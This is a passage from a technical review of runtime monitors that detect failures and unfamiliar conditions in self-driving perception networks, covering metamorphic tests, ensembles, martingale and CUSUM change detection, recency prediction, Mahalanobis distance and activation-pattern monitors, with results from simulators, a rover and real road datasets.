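Here s is the steering for the original image and s′ is the steering for the mirrored one. A network that steers 0.10 on the original should steer −0.10 on the mirror image. If it steers 0.02 instead, the score is 0.12.

This test can catch some errors on which an ensemble agrees. If every copy has learned to pull to the right in snow and predicts 0.10 for both the original and the mirrored image, the ensemble's variance is close to zero but MarMot's score is 0.20. The test would miss a symmetrical error, such as following a snowbank on whichever side it appears.

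MarMot's other four alterations darken the pixels, raise the contrast, add noise and blur the image slightly. None of them should change the steering. The "contrast" alteration actually sets the colour saturation of every pixel to the same value. Each alteration needs only one extra run of the driving network. The alarm threshold is 10% above the highest score seen in normal driving.

Ayerdi and colleagues applied MarMot to many of the same DAVE-2 recordings, with 65 failures in bad weather or changing light and 180 from damaged networks.

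| Monitor | Weather and light failures caught | Damaged-network failures caught | Normal recordings with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror image | 54% | 43% | 20% |
| MarMot, contrast | 17% | 88% | 20% |
| MarMot, added noise | 34% | 64% | 0% |
| SelfOracle, variational | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 22% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 16 runs | 17% | 46% | 20% |

The ensemble of 10 caught well over 90% of failures in the 2024 comparison but only about a quarter here. The high threshold explains part of this drop. The ensemble also had a lower AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, than SelfOracle for failures in bad weather or changing light (0.73 against 0.90). For damaged networks, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.42, which is below chance.

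The way the researchers built the ensembles may explain the result for damaged networks. Ayerdi and colleagues trained ten networks with the same kind of damage, so the copies could make the same mistakes. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without failing. Their healthy networks seem to have processed images recorded while a damaged network was driving, and to have disagreed once the car drifted into an unusual position. A fault in a manufacturer's training data would probably affect every copy, which makes the less favourable result more realistic.

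### A small robot on a real track

Ayerdi and colleagues also tested MarMot with a real camera, on a small rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits at about 0.4 metres a second. They filtered some of the images to add fog, noise or blur. They also darkened the room, shone a torch at the rover, covered the tape or placed obstacles beside it.

The mirror test caught 35% of failures with filtered images on one circuit and 65% on the other, and 44% and 56% with physical disturbances. An ensemble of 10 models caught 31% and 37% with filters, but only 11% with physical disturbances on either circuit. Monte Carlo dropout caught no failures with filters or physical disturbances. The physical tests included only nine drives per circuit, so one drive changes the result by 11 percentage points.

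MarMot also raised false alarms under milder disturbances that did not make the rover fail. On the first circuit, the mirror test raised an alarm in 50% of harmless drives with filtered images but in only 35% of drives that ended in failure. On the second circuit, the figures were 8% and 65%, a useful difference. A developer would therefore have to test the alarm on each type of road with both harmless and harmful disturbances.

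Warning time was also short. After a filter or physical disturbance began, the rover left the track in an average of about seven seconds on one circuit and five on the other. All the monitors became much less effective at predicting failures caused by filters when they had to raise the alarm one or two seconds earlier. On the rover's small computer, the ensemble took slightly more than the 100 milliseconds available per frame, and Monte Carlo dropout took about 175 milliseconds.

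Some of MarMot's alterations would be hard to use at night or on two-way roads. The darkening test subtracts 77 from each pixel's brightness on a scale of 0 to 255. On a dark road, where many pixels are below 77, this would turn much of the image black and might cause an alarm even if the network had steered correctly. On a two-way road, the mirror test makes a car keeping to the right appear to be on the left, and a network trained only on right-hand traffic may not have learned to steer symmetrically there.

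### Larger networks and real weather

The high scores for ensembles come from one small steering network on simulated tracks with no traffic. An ensemble of full perception networks needs far more computation. If a detector takes 25 milliseconds per frame, five copies running one after another take 125 milliseconds, but a camera at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame about every 33 milliseconds. Running the copies at the same time avoids the delay but requires about five times the computing power.

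Disagreement is also harder to measure in object detection. A steering prediction is a single number, but each copy of a detector produces a list of boxes, and the monitor has to match boxes that refer to the same object. The disagreement is useful if two of five copies find a pedestrian, but if all five miss the pedestrian, there are no boxes to compare, as with the partly hidden stop sign in NIST's road test.

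In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider repeated runs too slow for self-driving. Their system combines a camera with lidar, and each sensor's network estimates a variance for every pixel in a single run. The system multiplies each area by exp(−ηV), where V is the variance and η is a strength learned in training, so unreliable areas count for less. With η = 1, an area with zero variance keeps its full weight, while one with a variance of 3 keeps about 5%. The system can therefore still use the rest of the image when mud covers part of the lens.

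The variance estimate is trained on clean images with artificial faults added, along with a record of how badly each pixel is damaged. A high variance therefore mainly indicates a degraded image, whether or not the network makes an error. In the CARLA simulator, when one or both sensors had faults, the system drove better than others that combine the two sensors without such estimates. It also gives an overall uncertainty value that a safety system could use as an alarm.

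This approach reduces the cost, but the evidence still comes from a simulator. The camera faults include low light, flare, mud and motion blur, but not fog or rain. Tao and colleagues tested on new routes and fault severities, and acknowledge that the simulated faults do not cover everything that can happen to a real sensor. In real fog, several conditions change together, and nobody has an exact record of how much information each pixel has lost.

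## Detecting a gradual change: from day to night and from drizzle to heavy rain

The monitors described so far judge single images or a few seconds of driving. This works less well at dusk or when drizzle slowly turns into heavy rain, because no single frame stands out from those before it. Suppose a monitor marks the strangest 5% of nominal frames as suspicious, and fading light raises the share of marked frames to 10%. One suspicious frame is weak evidence of a change, because such frames also occur in good light. But among 1,000 independent frames, about 100 would be suspicious instead of about 50, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A sequential test adds up this evidence as frames arrive and raises an alarm once there is enough.

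### Combining evidence from many images

The test first converts a measure of each image's strangeness, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error, into a p-value. The developer sets aside calibration images from nominal driving that were not used to train the autoencoder. The p-value is the share of these images that are at least as strange as the new one, so 20 out of 2,000 gives a p-value of 0.01. In nominal conditions the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 1% of frames have a p-value of 0.01 or less. As conditions become less familiar, small p-values become more common.

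The test then combines the p-values into a single score, M. It starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by 0.5 · p^(−0.5). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, so three in a row raise it to 125. A p-value of 0.25 leaves M unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is

∫₀¹ 0.5 · p^(−0.5) dp = 1

so on average M neither grows nor shrinks. A sequence with this property is a martingale, which *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares to a fair game. M is then the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the next p-value will be small. If the gambler becomes rich, the p-values are probably not evenly spread.

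### The 1% guarantee

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm and stops when M reaches 100. Every bet is fair, so the average final value of M over many nominal drives is still 1. If a share q of these drives ends in an alarm, those drives contribute at least 100q to the average, and the others contribute at least zero because M is never negative. So 100q is at most 1, and q is at most 1%.

This result is known as Ville's inequality. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. The 1% is the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs, whereas an ordinary false alarm rate applies to each frame. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, not how quickly the test detects a real change.

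The test becomes slower to detect a change the longer conditions stay nominal. The average of M stays at 1 only because of rare large gains, and in a typical nominal drive M shrinks by about 18% per frame. After 100 frames it is about 4 billionths, and reaching 100 would then take 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row instead of three. After half an hour of daylight at 30 frames a second, it would take over 6,000 such p-values in a row, or more than three and a half minutes of highly unusual images.

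Vovk and colleagues avoid this with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which divides M by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the result reaches a threshold c, so earlier losses no longer matter. However, the guarantee is weaker. In nominal conditions, the average time to a false alarm is at least c frames, which could be as little as three seconds with c = 100. Guaranteeing an average of at least an hour would require c = 108,000. This threshold is still practical, because eight p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to reach it.

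### Why video breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning every order of the images is equally likely. Shuffled photographs from many separate drives meet this condition, but consecutive video frames don't, because neighbouring frames look alike.

For example, a car might wait behind a lorry with an unusual picture on its back. If each frame has a p-value of 0.2, which is quite ordinary, M grows by about 12% per frame and passes 100 after 42 frames, or 1.4 seconds. This happens because the test treats the 42 frames as separate pieces of evidence, although they all show the same lorry.

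The calibration images cause a second, subtler problem. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that comparing every new image with the same calibration set makes the p-values depend on each other. If the set contains few strange images, many harmless new ones will look strange. With 99 calibration images, a new image has a 1/100 probability of taking any given place in the ranking. Once an image has taken a place, the probability that the next one takes it too rises to 2/101, almost double. Kuang and Xia correct each bet for this, which restores the guarantee. Their method still assumes independent images, so it does not solve the problem of the lorry.

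*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that each centred score averages zero given all earlier observations. Raw scores from video would often violate this assumption too, because a high score in one frame makes a high score in the next more likely.

### Rising rain in a simulated emergency-braking system

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested martingale monitors on a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle. In the CARLA simulator, the car starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. A DNN estimates the distance to the vehicle from camera images 20 times a second. A second learned component uses this distance and the car's speed to control the brakes. The goal is to stop 1 to 3 metres short of the vehicle. In one nominal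 run, the car stopped after 7 seconds, 1.98 metres from the vehicle.

CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the distance network on 8,160 images with settings from 0 to 20, and its average error on test images was 0.56 metres. In the test runs, precipitation started between 0 and 10 and then rose steadily for several seconds. It stayed within the training range in 108 runs and exceeded it in the other 92. The rain changed only the images, not tyre grip, so any additional collisions would be due to perception errors.

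In one of the rainy runs, precipitation passed 20 after 2 seconds. The error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the vehicle in front.

Cai and Koutsoukos built two monitors that handle the problem of similar frames in different ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, which can rebuild the same image in several slightly different ways. For each frame, it produces, for example, ten rebuilt versions, measures the error of each, and converts the errors into ten p-values by comparing them with the errors on 2,040 calibration images. It combines these p-values into a value of M for that frame alone. To do this, it averages over all bets of the form ε · p^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1, instead of always using the factor 0.5 · p^(−0.5).

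A running total S then collects evidence across frames:

S_new = max(0, S_old + log M − δ)

The constant δ cancels the small values of log M that occur in nominal conditions, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one setting, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If log M were 20 in every frame, S would grow by 14 per frame and cross the threshold after 12 frames. A single unusual frame would usually not trigger an alarm. In a nominal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly and M rose, but it fell again once the car had passed the sign.

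The second monitor uses a network trained to map nominal images close to a single point, and measures an image's strangeness by its distance from that point. It computes one p-value per frame, combines the p-values from the last 5, 10 or 20 frames into M, and compares log M with a threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that frames within such a short window differ mainly by random noise and are therefore roughly exchangeable.

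The table shows some of the 12 reported settings. "Combined" is the number of rebuilt images per frame for the autoencoder and the number of frames in the window for the distance monitor.

| Monitor | Combined | False alarms | Missed | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 19.84 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.65 |
| Distance | 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 20.85 |
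| Distance | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.78 |
| Distance | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.29 |

No setting missed a rainy run or raised more than two false alarms. The average delay was under 20 frames, or 1 second, in all settings but one.

These are good results, but the test was short. If each run lasted about 7 seconds, the 108 nominal runs amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. Having no false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. The researchers also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently using the same 200 runs, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

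Neither monitor has the 1% guarantee in practice. Ten rebuilt versions of one frame all measure the same scene, so if the scene is unusual but harmless, all ten p-values may be small. The short window has the same weakness, since a road sign can easily stay in view for half a second. The distance monitor that combined 10 frames used a threshold of 14 for log M. If the logarithm is natural, M had to reach about 1.2 million, far more than the 100 that would be enough for exchangeable data.

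The delay is counted from when precipitation passed 20, not from the first dangerous error. The simulation stopped at each alarm, so the test does not show whether the car could still have braked in time. A car at 95 km/h covers about 26 metres per second, a quarter of the initial distance. Cai and Koutsoukos also don't report how many of the 92 rainy runs would have ended in a collision, so some of the alarms may have been unnecessary.

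A separate test with a different driving network suggests that this matters. The researchers painted misleading black lines on a simulated road. Their monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

The distance monitor was faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten rebuilt images, but with twenty it took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

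### From day to night with recency prediction

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) replace the p-values with a prediction task in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*. Their monitor pairs each new image with a randomly chosen old one, shuffles the two, and has a neural network predict which is newer. If conditions have not changed, nothing in the images shows which is newer, so any network will be right half the time, however well it is trained. If it is right much more often than that, conditions have changed.

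The monitor again multiplies a score that starts at 1. After n predictions, of which s were right, it is

M = e^s / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

Each right prediction multiplies M by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. The two factors average to 1, so M is a martingale when predictions are right half the time, and a threshold of 100 again limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 right predictions in a row, so even a sudden, obvious change can't trigger the alarm sooner.

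The monitor uses only one image from each drive to keep the data exchangeable. Luo and colleagues explain that several unusual images from one drive might be no more evidence of a shift than one. They also retrain the network slightly after each new image so that it can learn to recognise changes absent from its original training data. This retraining took less than two seconds on a laptop.

Their main test used 1,000 simulated sequences of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, rather than road data. Each sequence was about 30 images long, and they drew one image from each. The 639 sequences between 8 am and 5 pm provided the old images. The 361 sequences between 5 pm and 10 pm then arrived in chronological order, as daylight turned to darkness.

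They compared recency prediction with two martingales based on p-values, following the method of Vovk and colleagues. One measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between each new image and the nearest training image. The other made the same comparison using visual features extracted by a separately trained network. All three methods used a threshold of 100, and they ran each test 100 times.

| Monitor | Average delay (images) | Missed | Average time of alarm |
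|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 of 100 | 5:12 pm |
| Distance between features | 37.44 | 1 of 100 | 5:30 pm |
| Distance between pixels | 161.18 | 34 of 100 | 7:25 pm |

In a separate simulation, an aircraft steered by a network trained only on morning images consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction therefore gave a warning 68 minutes ahead, while the monitor that compared pixels was on average more than an hour too late.

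The average delay of 14.45 images is close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have been right almost every time. This is impressive because images from just after 5 pm look much like those from earlier in the day. However, the researchers' claim of detection "up to 11x" faster comes from the comparison with the pixel-based monitor, a weak method for images. Recency prediction was about 2.6 times as fast as the feature-based monitor.

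Recency prediction's advantage also depended on the type of change. In another test, on small everyday photographs with artificial weather, it took 24.5 images to detect fog, compared with 27.8 for the pixel monitor. For snow, it took 24.2 images, while the pixel monitor took 269.6 and missed the change in 48% of trials.

With no shift, recency prediction raised a false alarm in 2 of 300 trials (0.7%), which is consistent with the guarantee. These trials used only morning images, with 200 new images in each trial.

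A car that contributes one image per journey would need at least 13 journeys to trigger the alarm. Luo and colleagues say the method is not meant to trigger a safety response within a single drive, so a single car driving into dusk would need a different monitor. The method suits an operator with many vehicles, who could collect 13 images from a city in seconds and stop sending out cars if the light is getting worse.

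### Detection delay and time between false alarms

Statisticians have studied this kind of problem for decades as change-point detection. The data follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to notice the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. Two measures describe how well a method does this:

- The mean time to false alarm is the average time until the first alarm if conditions never change.
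- The worst-case average detection delay is the average delay for the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable data before it.

The second measure is useful because the average delay can depend on luck. The alarm comes almost at once if a monitor's running total is just below the threshold when fog begins, but it takes longer if the total has to build up from zero.

The classic CUSUM procedure is optimal for the worst-case delay if the developer knows both distributions. After each observation x, it updates a total:

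S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(g(x) / f(x)))

Here f(x) is the probability density of x in nominal conditions and g(x) is its density after the change. An observation that is twice as likely after the change adds ln 2, or about 0.69. As *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes, developers usually don't know what the data will look like after the change. Martingales based on p-values avoid this problem by using only nominal data.

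A recent application of CUSUM monitors predictions of where other vehicles will go. The data need no labels, because the car can compare each prediction with the path the other vehicle then takes. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the prediction errors alternate between a low level in simple traffic and a high level in dense traffic. A single threshold would therefore be too sensitive in a city centre or too slow on a motorway. Their version of CUSUM estimates which level applies and adjusts the calculation and the threshold to match.

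In simulated sequences where traffic switched fairly realistically between the two levels, this reduced the worst-case delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps and raised the mean time to false alarm from about 1,200 to 2,240 steps. But at ten predictions a second, 2,240 steps is less than four minutes, so the monitor would still raise about 16 false alarms an hour.

Raising the threshold would make false alarms much rarer with a comparatively small increase in delay. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) prove for a related method that the worst-case delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the mean time to false alarm grows at least exponentially. Doubling the threshold would roughly double the delay, but it could reduce false alarms from one every 1,000 steps to one every million. The proof assumes that the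 errors follow a particular statistical model, so a manufacturer would have to check the result on long recordings of real driving.

Neither study tested bad weather. Guo and Su created the changes by slightly altering recorded vehicle paths, and the later study presents this as a stand-in for hazards such as snow-covered roads. A monitor that relies on prediction errors would also miss some important failures in poor visibility. If the camera system never detects a car in the fog, it makes no prediction for that car, so there is no error to measure.

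### An alarm at every sunset

A monitor that reliably detects nightfall will raise an alarm every evening. The alarm is useful if the driving network has learned only from daytime images, like the aircraft's network that failed after 6:20 pm. If the network works well at night, the alarm is a nuisance and is predictable from the time of day.

Adding night images to the calibration set may not be enough to solve this problem. Suppose half the calibration images show night, and every night image has a higher reconstruction error than any day image. During a night drive, all p-values will be below 0.5. With the factor 0.5 · p^(−0.5), M then typically grows by about 17% per frame and passes 100 after roughly 30 frames, so the alarm would sound within about a second. A developer could avoid this by calibrating separately for day and night and using a light sensor to switch between the two sets.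 Dusk would probably need its own set.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes. Their test raises an alarm only when there is high statistical confidence that the model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if a detector misses at most 11% of pedestrians in nominal conditions and the developer tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once there is high confidence that the miss rate exceeds 16%. Nightfall alone would not trigger it. The test's limit on false alarms still holds if conditions keep drifting, provided that the observations are independent.

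This is the right quantity to monitor, but measuring it requires correct labels for at least some of the images. The test therefore suits a manufacturer that labels a sample of images from its fleet, not a car during a drive.

Vovk and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of strangeness score matters. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the data to red wines. A score that measured only how different the new wines were from the training data, not whether the predictions had become worse, raised the alarm fastest, after a median of 29 wines. Scores based on prediction errors took between 55 and 720 wines, depending on the model and the score. An error-based score would raise no alarm if the model still predicted well after the change, which Vovk and colleagues consider sensible because such a model needs no retraining.

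Luo and colleagues defend alarms that come before any loss of performance. A network's accuracy may barely change as the light fades, then collapse. An average error rate can also stay constant while the errors move to more dangerous situations. But an operator who responded to early alarms by grounding the simulated aircraft at 5:12 pm every day would lose over an hour in which it could still taxi safely.

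*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to raise an alarm only for changes that increase the model's errors, using only unlabelled inputs and controlling the false alarm rate. Without labels, the test has to estimate the errors, and this estimate may itself become unreliable in the dark.

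## Unfamiliar-image detectors tested on real road images

Researchers used simulators to test most of the monitors described so far, but have tested two other kinds of detector with real cameras. Both raise an alarm when the values that a network computes from an image are unlike the ones from training.

### Distance from the training examples

A network layer turns an image, or one pixel of it, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The simplest check tests each number separately. If a number is normally distributed in training, about 99.7% of its values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so a value further out is suspicious. But Cheng and colleagues explain that this check can miss an unusual combination of numbers that are each ordinary on their own.

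The Mahalanobis distance takes the combination into account. Lee and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2018. For a feature vector z and a predicted class c, it is

M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the training vectors for class c, and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

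Suppose a class has two features, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. For a vector (a, b), the formula becomes

M² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

The vector (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1 and (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9, although both are equally far from the mean in a straight line and neither has a value more than two standard deviations out. The distance for (2, −2) is larger because the two features rarely moved so far in opposite directions in training. A threshold of 3 would therefore flag only (2, −2).

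The method works best if the training vectors of a class form a single oval cloud. If a network represents cars by day and cars by night as two separate clouds, the mean lies in the gap between them. An unfamiliar image whose vector falls in that gap would then have a short distance to the mean.

### Activation patterns and ranges

The second kind of detector records how individual neurons (the network's computing units) responded during training. A range monitor stores each neuron's lowest and highest values and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. A pattern monitor records only whether each neuron was on (1) or off (0), and raises an alarm when a new image produces a combination that is not on record.

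If three neurons produced only the patterns 110 and 100 in training, the pattern 011 would cause an alarm. So would 111, although it differs from 110 in only one place. Developers can let a pattern differ from a known one in one or more places without causing an alarm. Some tolerance is necessary because 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

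These records are quick to check, but they leave out information that the Mahalanobis distance uses. A range monitor would accept the vector (2, −2) from the earlier example because both values are ordinary. A pattern monitor using only those two neurons would also accept it, because about 7% of the training vectors would have a positive first value and a negative second one.

Dario and colleagues tested a layer monitor on foggy runway images, and it missed nearly three quarters of the errors. It was a range monitor with several sets of ranges.

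### A provable limit on false alarms

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a test of a neuron activation monitor on a laboratory race track. Tiny changes in lighting during the day pushed neurons outside their recorded behaviour, although nothing was wrong. Cheng considers even a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving. An alarm is supposed to make the car drive more cautiously or switch off some functions, and at 10 frames a second, a 1% rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

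Cheng's solution is to record the values each neuron could have produced if the training image had been slightly different. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b from two pixels with brightness a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, its value is 0.7. If each brightness may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The monitor records this whole range. If the neuron counts as on above 0.5, it could be on or off, so a pattern monitor records both. The software uses each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's.

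This gives a guarantee. If every pixel of a new image is within the permitted change Δ of the same pixel in some training image, the monitor cannot raise an alarm. (Developers can also apply Δ to the values of an inner layer instead of the pixels.)

On the race track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected about as many of the situations missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. Cheng does not give the detection rates. At 10 frames a second, a rate of 0.125% would be about 45 false alarms an hour if each frame counts separately.

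The guarantee applies to few images from real driving. When a car is half a metre further along the road, many pixels will differ from those in every training image by more than a small Δ. A large Δ would cover more images but widen the ranges until the monitor hardly ever raised an alarm. Cheng also found that some monitors had no false alarms but gave only a few warnings of any kind.

### Trading error for coverage

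In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied the Mahalanobis distance to every pixel of real road images. They used PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, all segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The feature vector for each pixel was the network's output, with one value for each of 19 classes, rather than the values of an inner layer. They estimated the mean and covariance for each class from up to a million correctly labelled training pixels.

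A monitor of this kind can leave individual pixels unclassified. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that it keeps, and risk is 100% minus the intersection over union on the pixels it keeps. Henriksson and colleagues used a risk of at most 15% with at least 50% coverage as an example of a safety requirement.

The table shows results for PSPNet and the larger version of DeepLabv3+. "Kept" is the coverage at 15% risk.

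| Test images | Number | DeepLabv3+, risk with no rejection | DeepLabv3+, kept | PSPNet, risk with no rejection | PSPNet, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 500 | 19.1% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 99.2% |
| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 12,276 | 25.3% | 93.5% | 27.2% | 86.2% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 41,277 | 31.2% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 0.3% |
| BDD100K, USA | 3,281 | 42.6% | 0.6% | 53.1% | 0.1% |
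| BDD100K, Israel | 362 | 42.7% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 0.2% |

The method worked well on datasets where the networks already performed well. On KITTI-360, discarding 6.5% of the pixels lowered DeepLabv3+'s risk from 25% to 15%. On BDD100K, which was recorded in the USA, meeting the same 15% limit left only 0.6% of the pixels, an area of about 75 × 75 pixels in a 1280 × 720 image.

Another point on the BDD100K curve shows the trade-off better. To keep half the pixels, DeepLabv3+ had to accept a risk of 28.6%, compared with about 43% without rejection. What this means in pixels depends on the scene. With two classes of equal size and equally many errors in each direction, a risk of 43% means that about 27 of every 100 pixels are wrong, and a risk of 28.6% means that one in six is. The monitor would then discard 50 of every 100 pixels, about 19 of them wrong and 31 right. Discarding 50 at random would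 remove about 14 wrong ones. The distance therefore helps, but the planner loses half the image and still gets about 8 wrong pixels among the 50 that remain. (The real shares of wrong pixels are probably lower, because risk is an average over classes and rare classes tend to do worst.)

The distance also became less informative as errors became more common. The AUROC for DeepLabv3+ was 0.88 on Cityscapes but 0.73 on the American BDD100K images and 0.69 on A2D2. For PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk because it removed correct pixels and kept wrong ones.

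These are best-case results because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds for each image, spread between that image's smallest and largest distance. They acknowledge that a car could not do this while driving.

The test also provides little evidence about the effects of darkness or weather. Cityscapes shows clear days, while BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, but the results are not broken down by condition. BDD100K also comes from other countries and has different camera angles, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely, for example by separating cobbled streets from ordinary ones. Any of these differences could account for much of the extra error.

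### The argument that unfamiliarity is not failure

Guérin and colleagues start from the premise that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs. On this view, detecting unfamiliar images is useful only as a substitute for detecting wrong outputs, and it assumes that a network is right on images like those it was trained on and wrong on all others. They give several reasons to doubt that this substitute works.

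Nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. In the test with brightened photographs, accuracy dropped further, to 55.2% and 37.9%, at brightness factors of 3 and 4, with no natural point at which to draw the line. The paper also cites a mathematical result that new images almost never lie between the training images in pixel space, so even ordinary test images are new in a strict sense.

A network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject some correct answers and miss some errors. For example, given 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 brightened by a factor of 2, the network gets 63 of the ordinary ones and 196 of the brightened ones wrong. A detector that rejects exactly the brightened photographs catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but also rejects 804 correct answers.

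Guérin and colleagues ran this test on 27 collections of unfamiliar images, using two networks for each. They simulated a perfect detector by using their record of which images they had added. When the added images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector's median recall of errors was below 93%. It was lower still for changes in brightness, blur or resolution. In those cases the detector also rejected many correct outputs, which can't happen with unknown classes because none of the network's possible outputs is correct.

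Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or to detect unfamiliar images. A range monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose by the usual benchmark, unfamiliar-image detection, might therefore pick the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should count the errors a monitor catches, since test images have labels. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopted this standard.

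By the same argument, a monitor shouldn't treat training images that the network gets wrong as examples of safe input. Leaving these images out raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%.

All these tests used small photographs of objects or house numbers. The runway test by Dario and colleagues is closer to driving. Besides the foggy images, it included 2,212 images without added corruption, and the network made errors on 20.2% of them. The monitor that checked brightness, saturation and similar properties rejected 19.1% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, about as many as random rejection would catch. The range monitor rejected 10.6% and also caught 20% of the errors, almost twice as many as rejecting the same share of images at random would catch.

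### The case for flagging untested conditions

The main defense of flagging unfamiliar images is that nobody has measured the network's accuracy in the conditions they show. If a pedestrian detector misses 5% of the people in a test on 10,000 daytime images, it may do just as well at night, but the developer can't conclude that from the daytime test.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three gaps, using road signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that appears in the training images. An unfamiliar-image detector can help with the first two gaps. The third gap produces errors on familiar images, which only a monitor designed to detect errors can catch.

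Dario and colleagues, whose team includes Guérin, now recommend using both kinds of monitor together with a check of the operating conditions. On the uncorrupted runway images, the three together caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught nearly as many errors. The team accepts that this rejection rate makes the monitors unsuitable for safety-critical use at present.

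The reply gives a convincing reason to stop or slow down in untested conditions, but a weaker reason to keep the alarm once tests have shown that the network works well in those conditions.

### Light and weather compared with new objects

Many benchmarks for unfamiliar-image detectors count an alarm caused only by darkness as a false alarm. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector for image classifiers, explains that an image of an unknown class usually counts as unfamiliar, but a known class in different light counts as familiar because the classifier should still recognise it. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise adds images with a changed appearance to the familiar set. A high score on such a benchmark therefore does not mean that a detector would detect fog or darkness.

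Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, counted both kinds of change as unfamiliar. Their detectors take features from a foundation model, a large network trained on a wide variety of images, and estimate how common those features are among the driving network's training images. They compared these detectors with older methods that use a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table shows the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

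| Method | Real obstacles on the road | Artificially inserted objects | Heavy artificial fog | Artificial raindrops on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the network's output | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm (gradients in the network) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Best foundation-model detector | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

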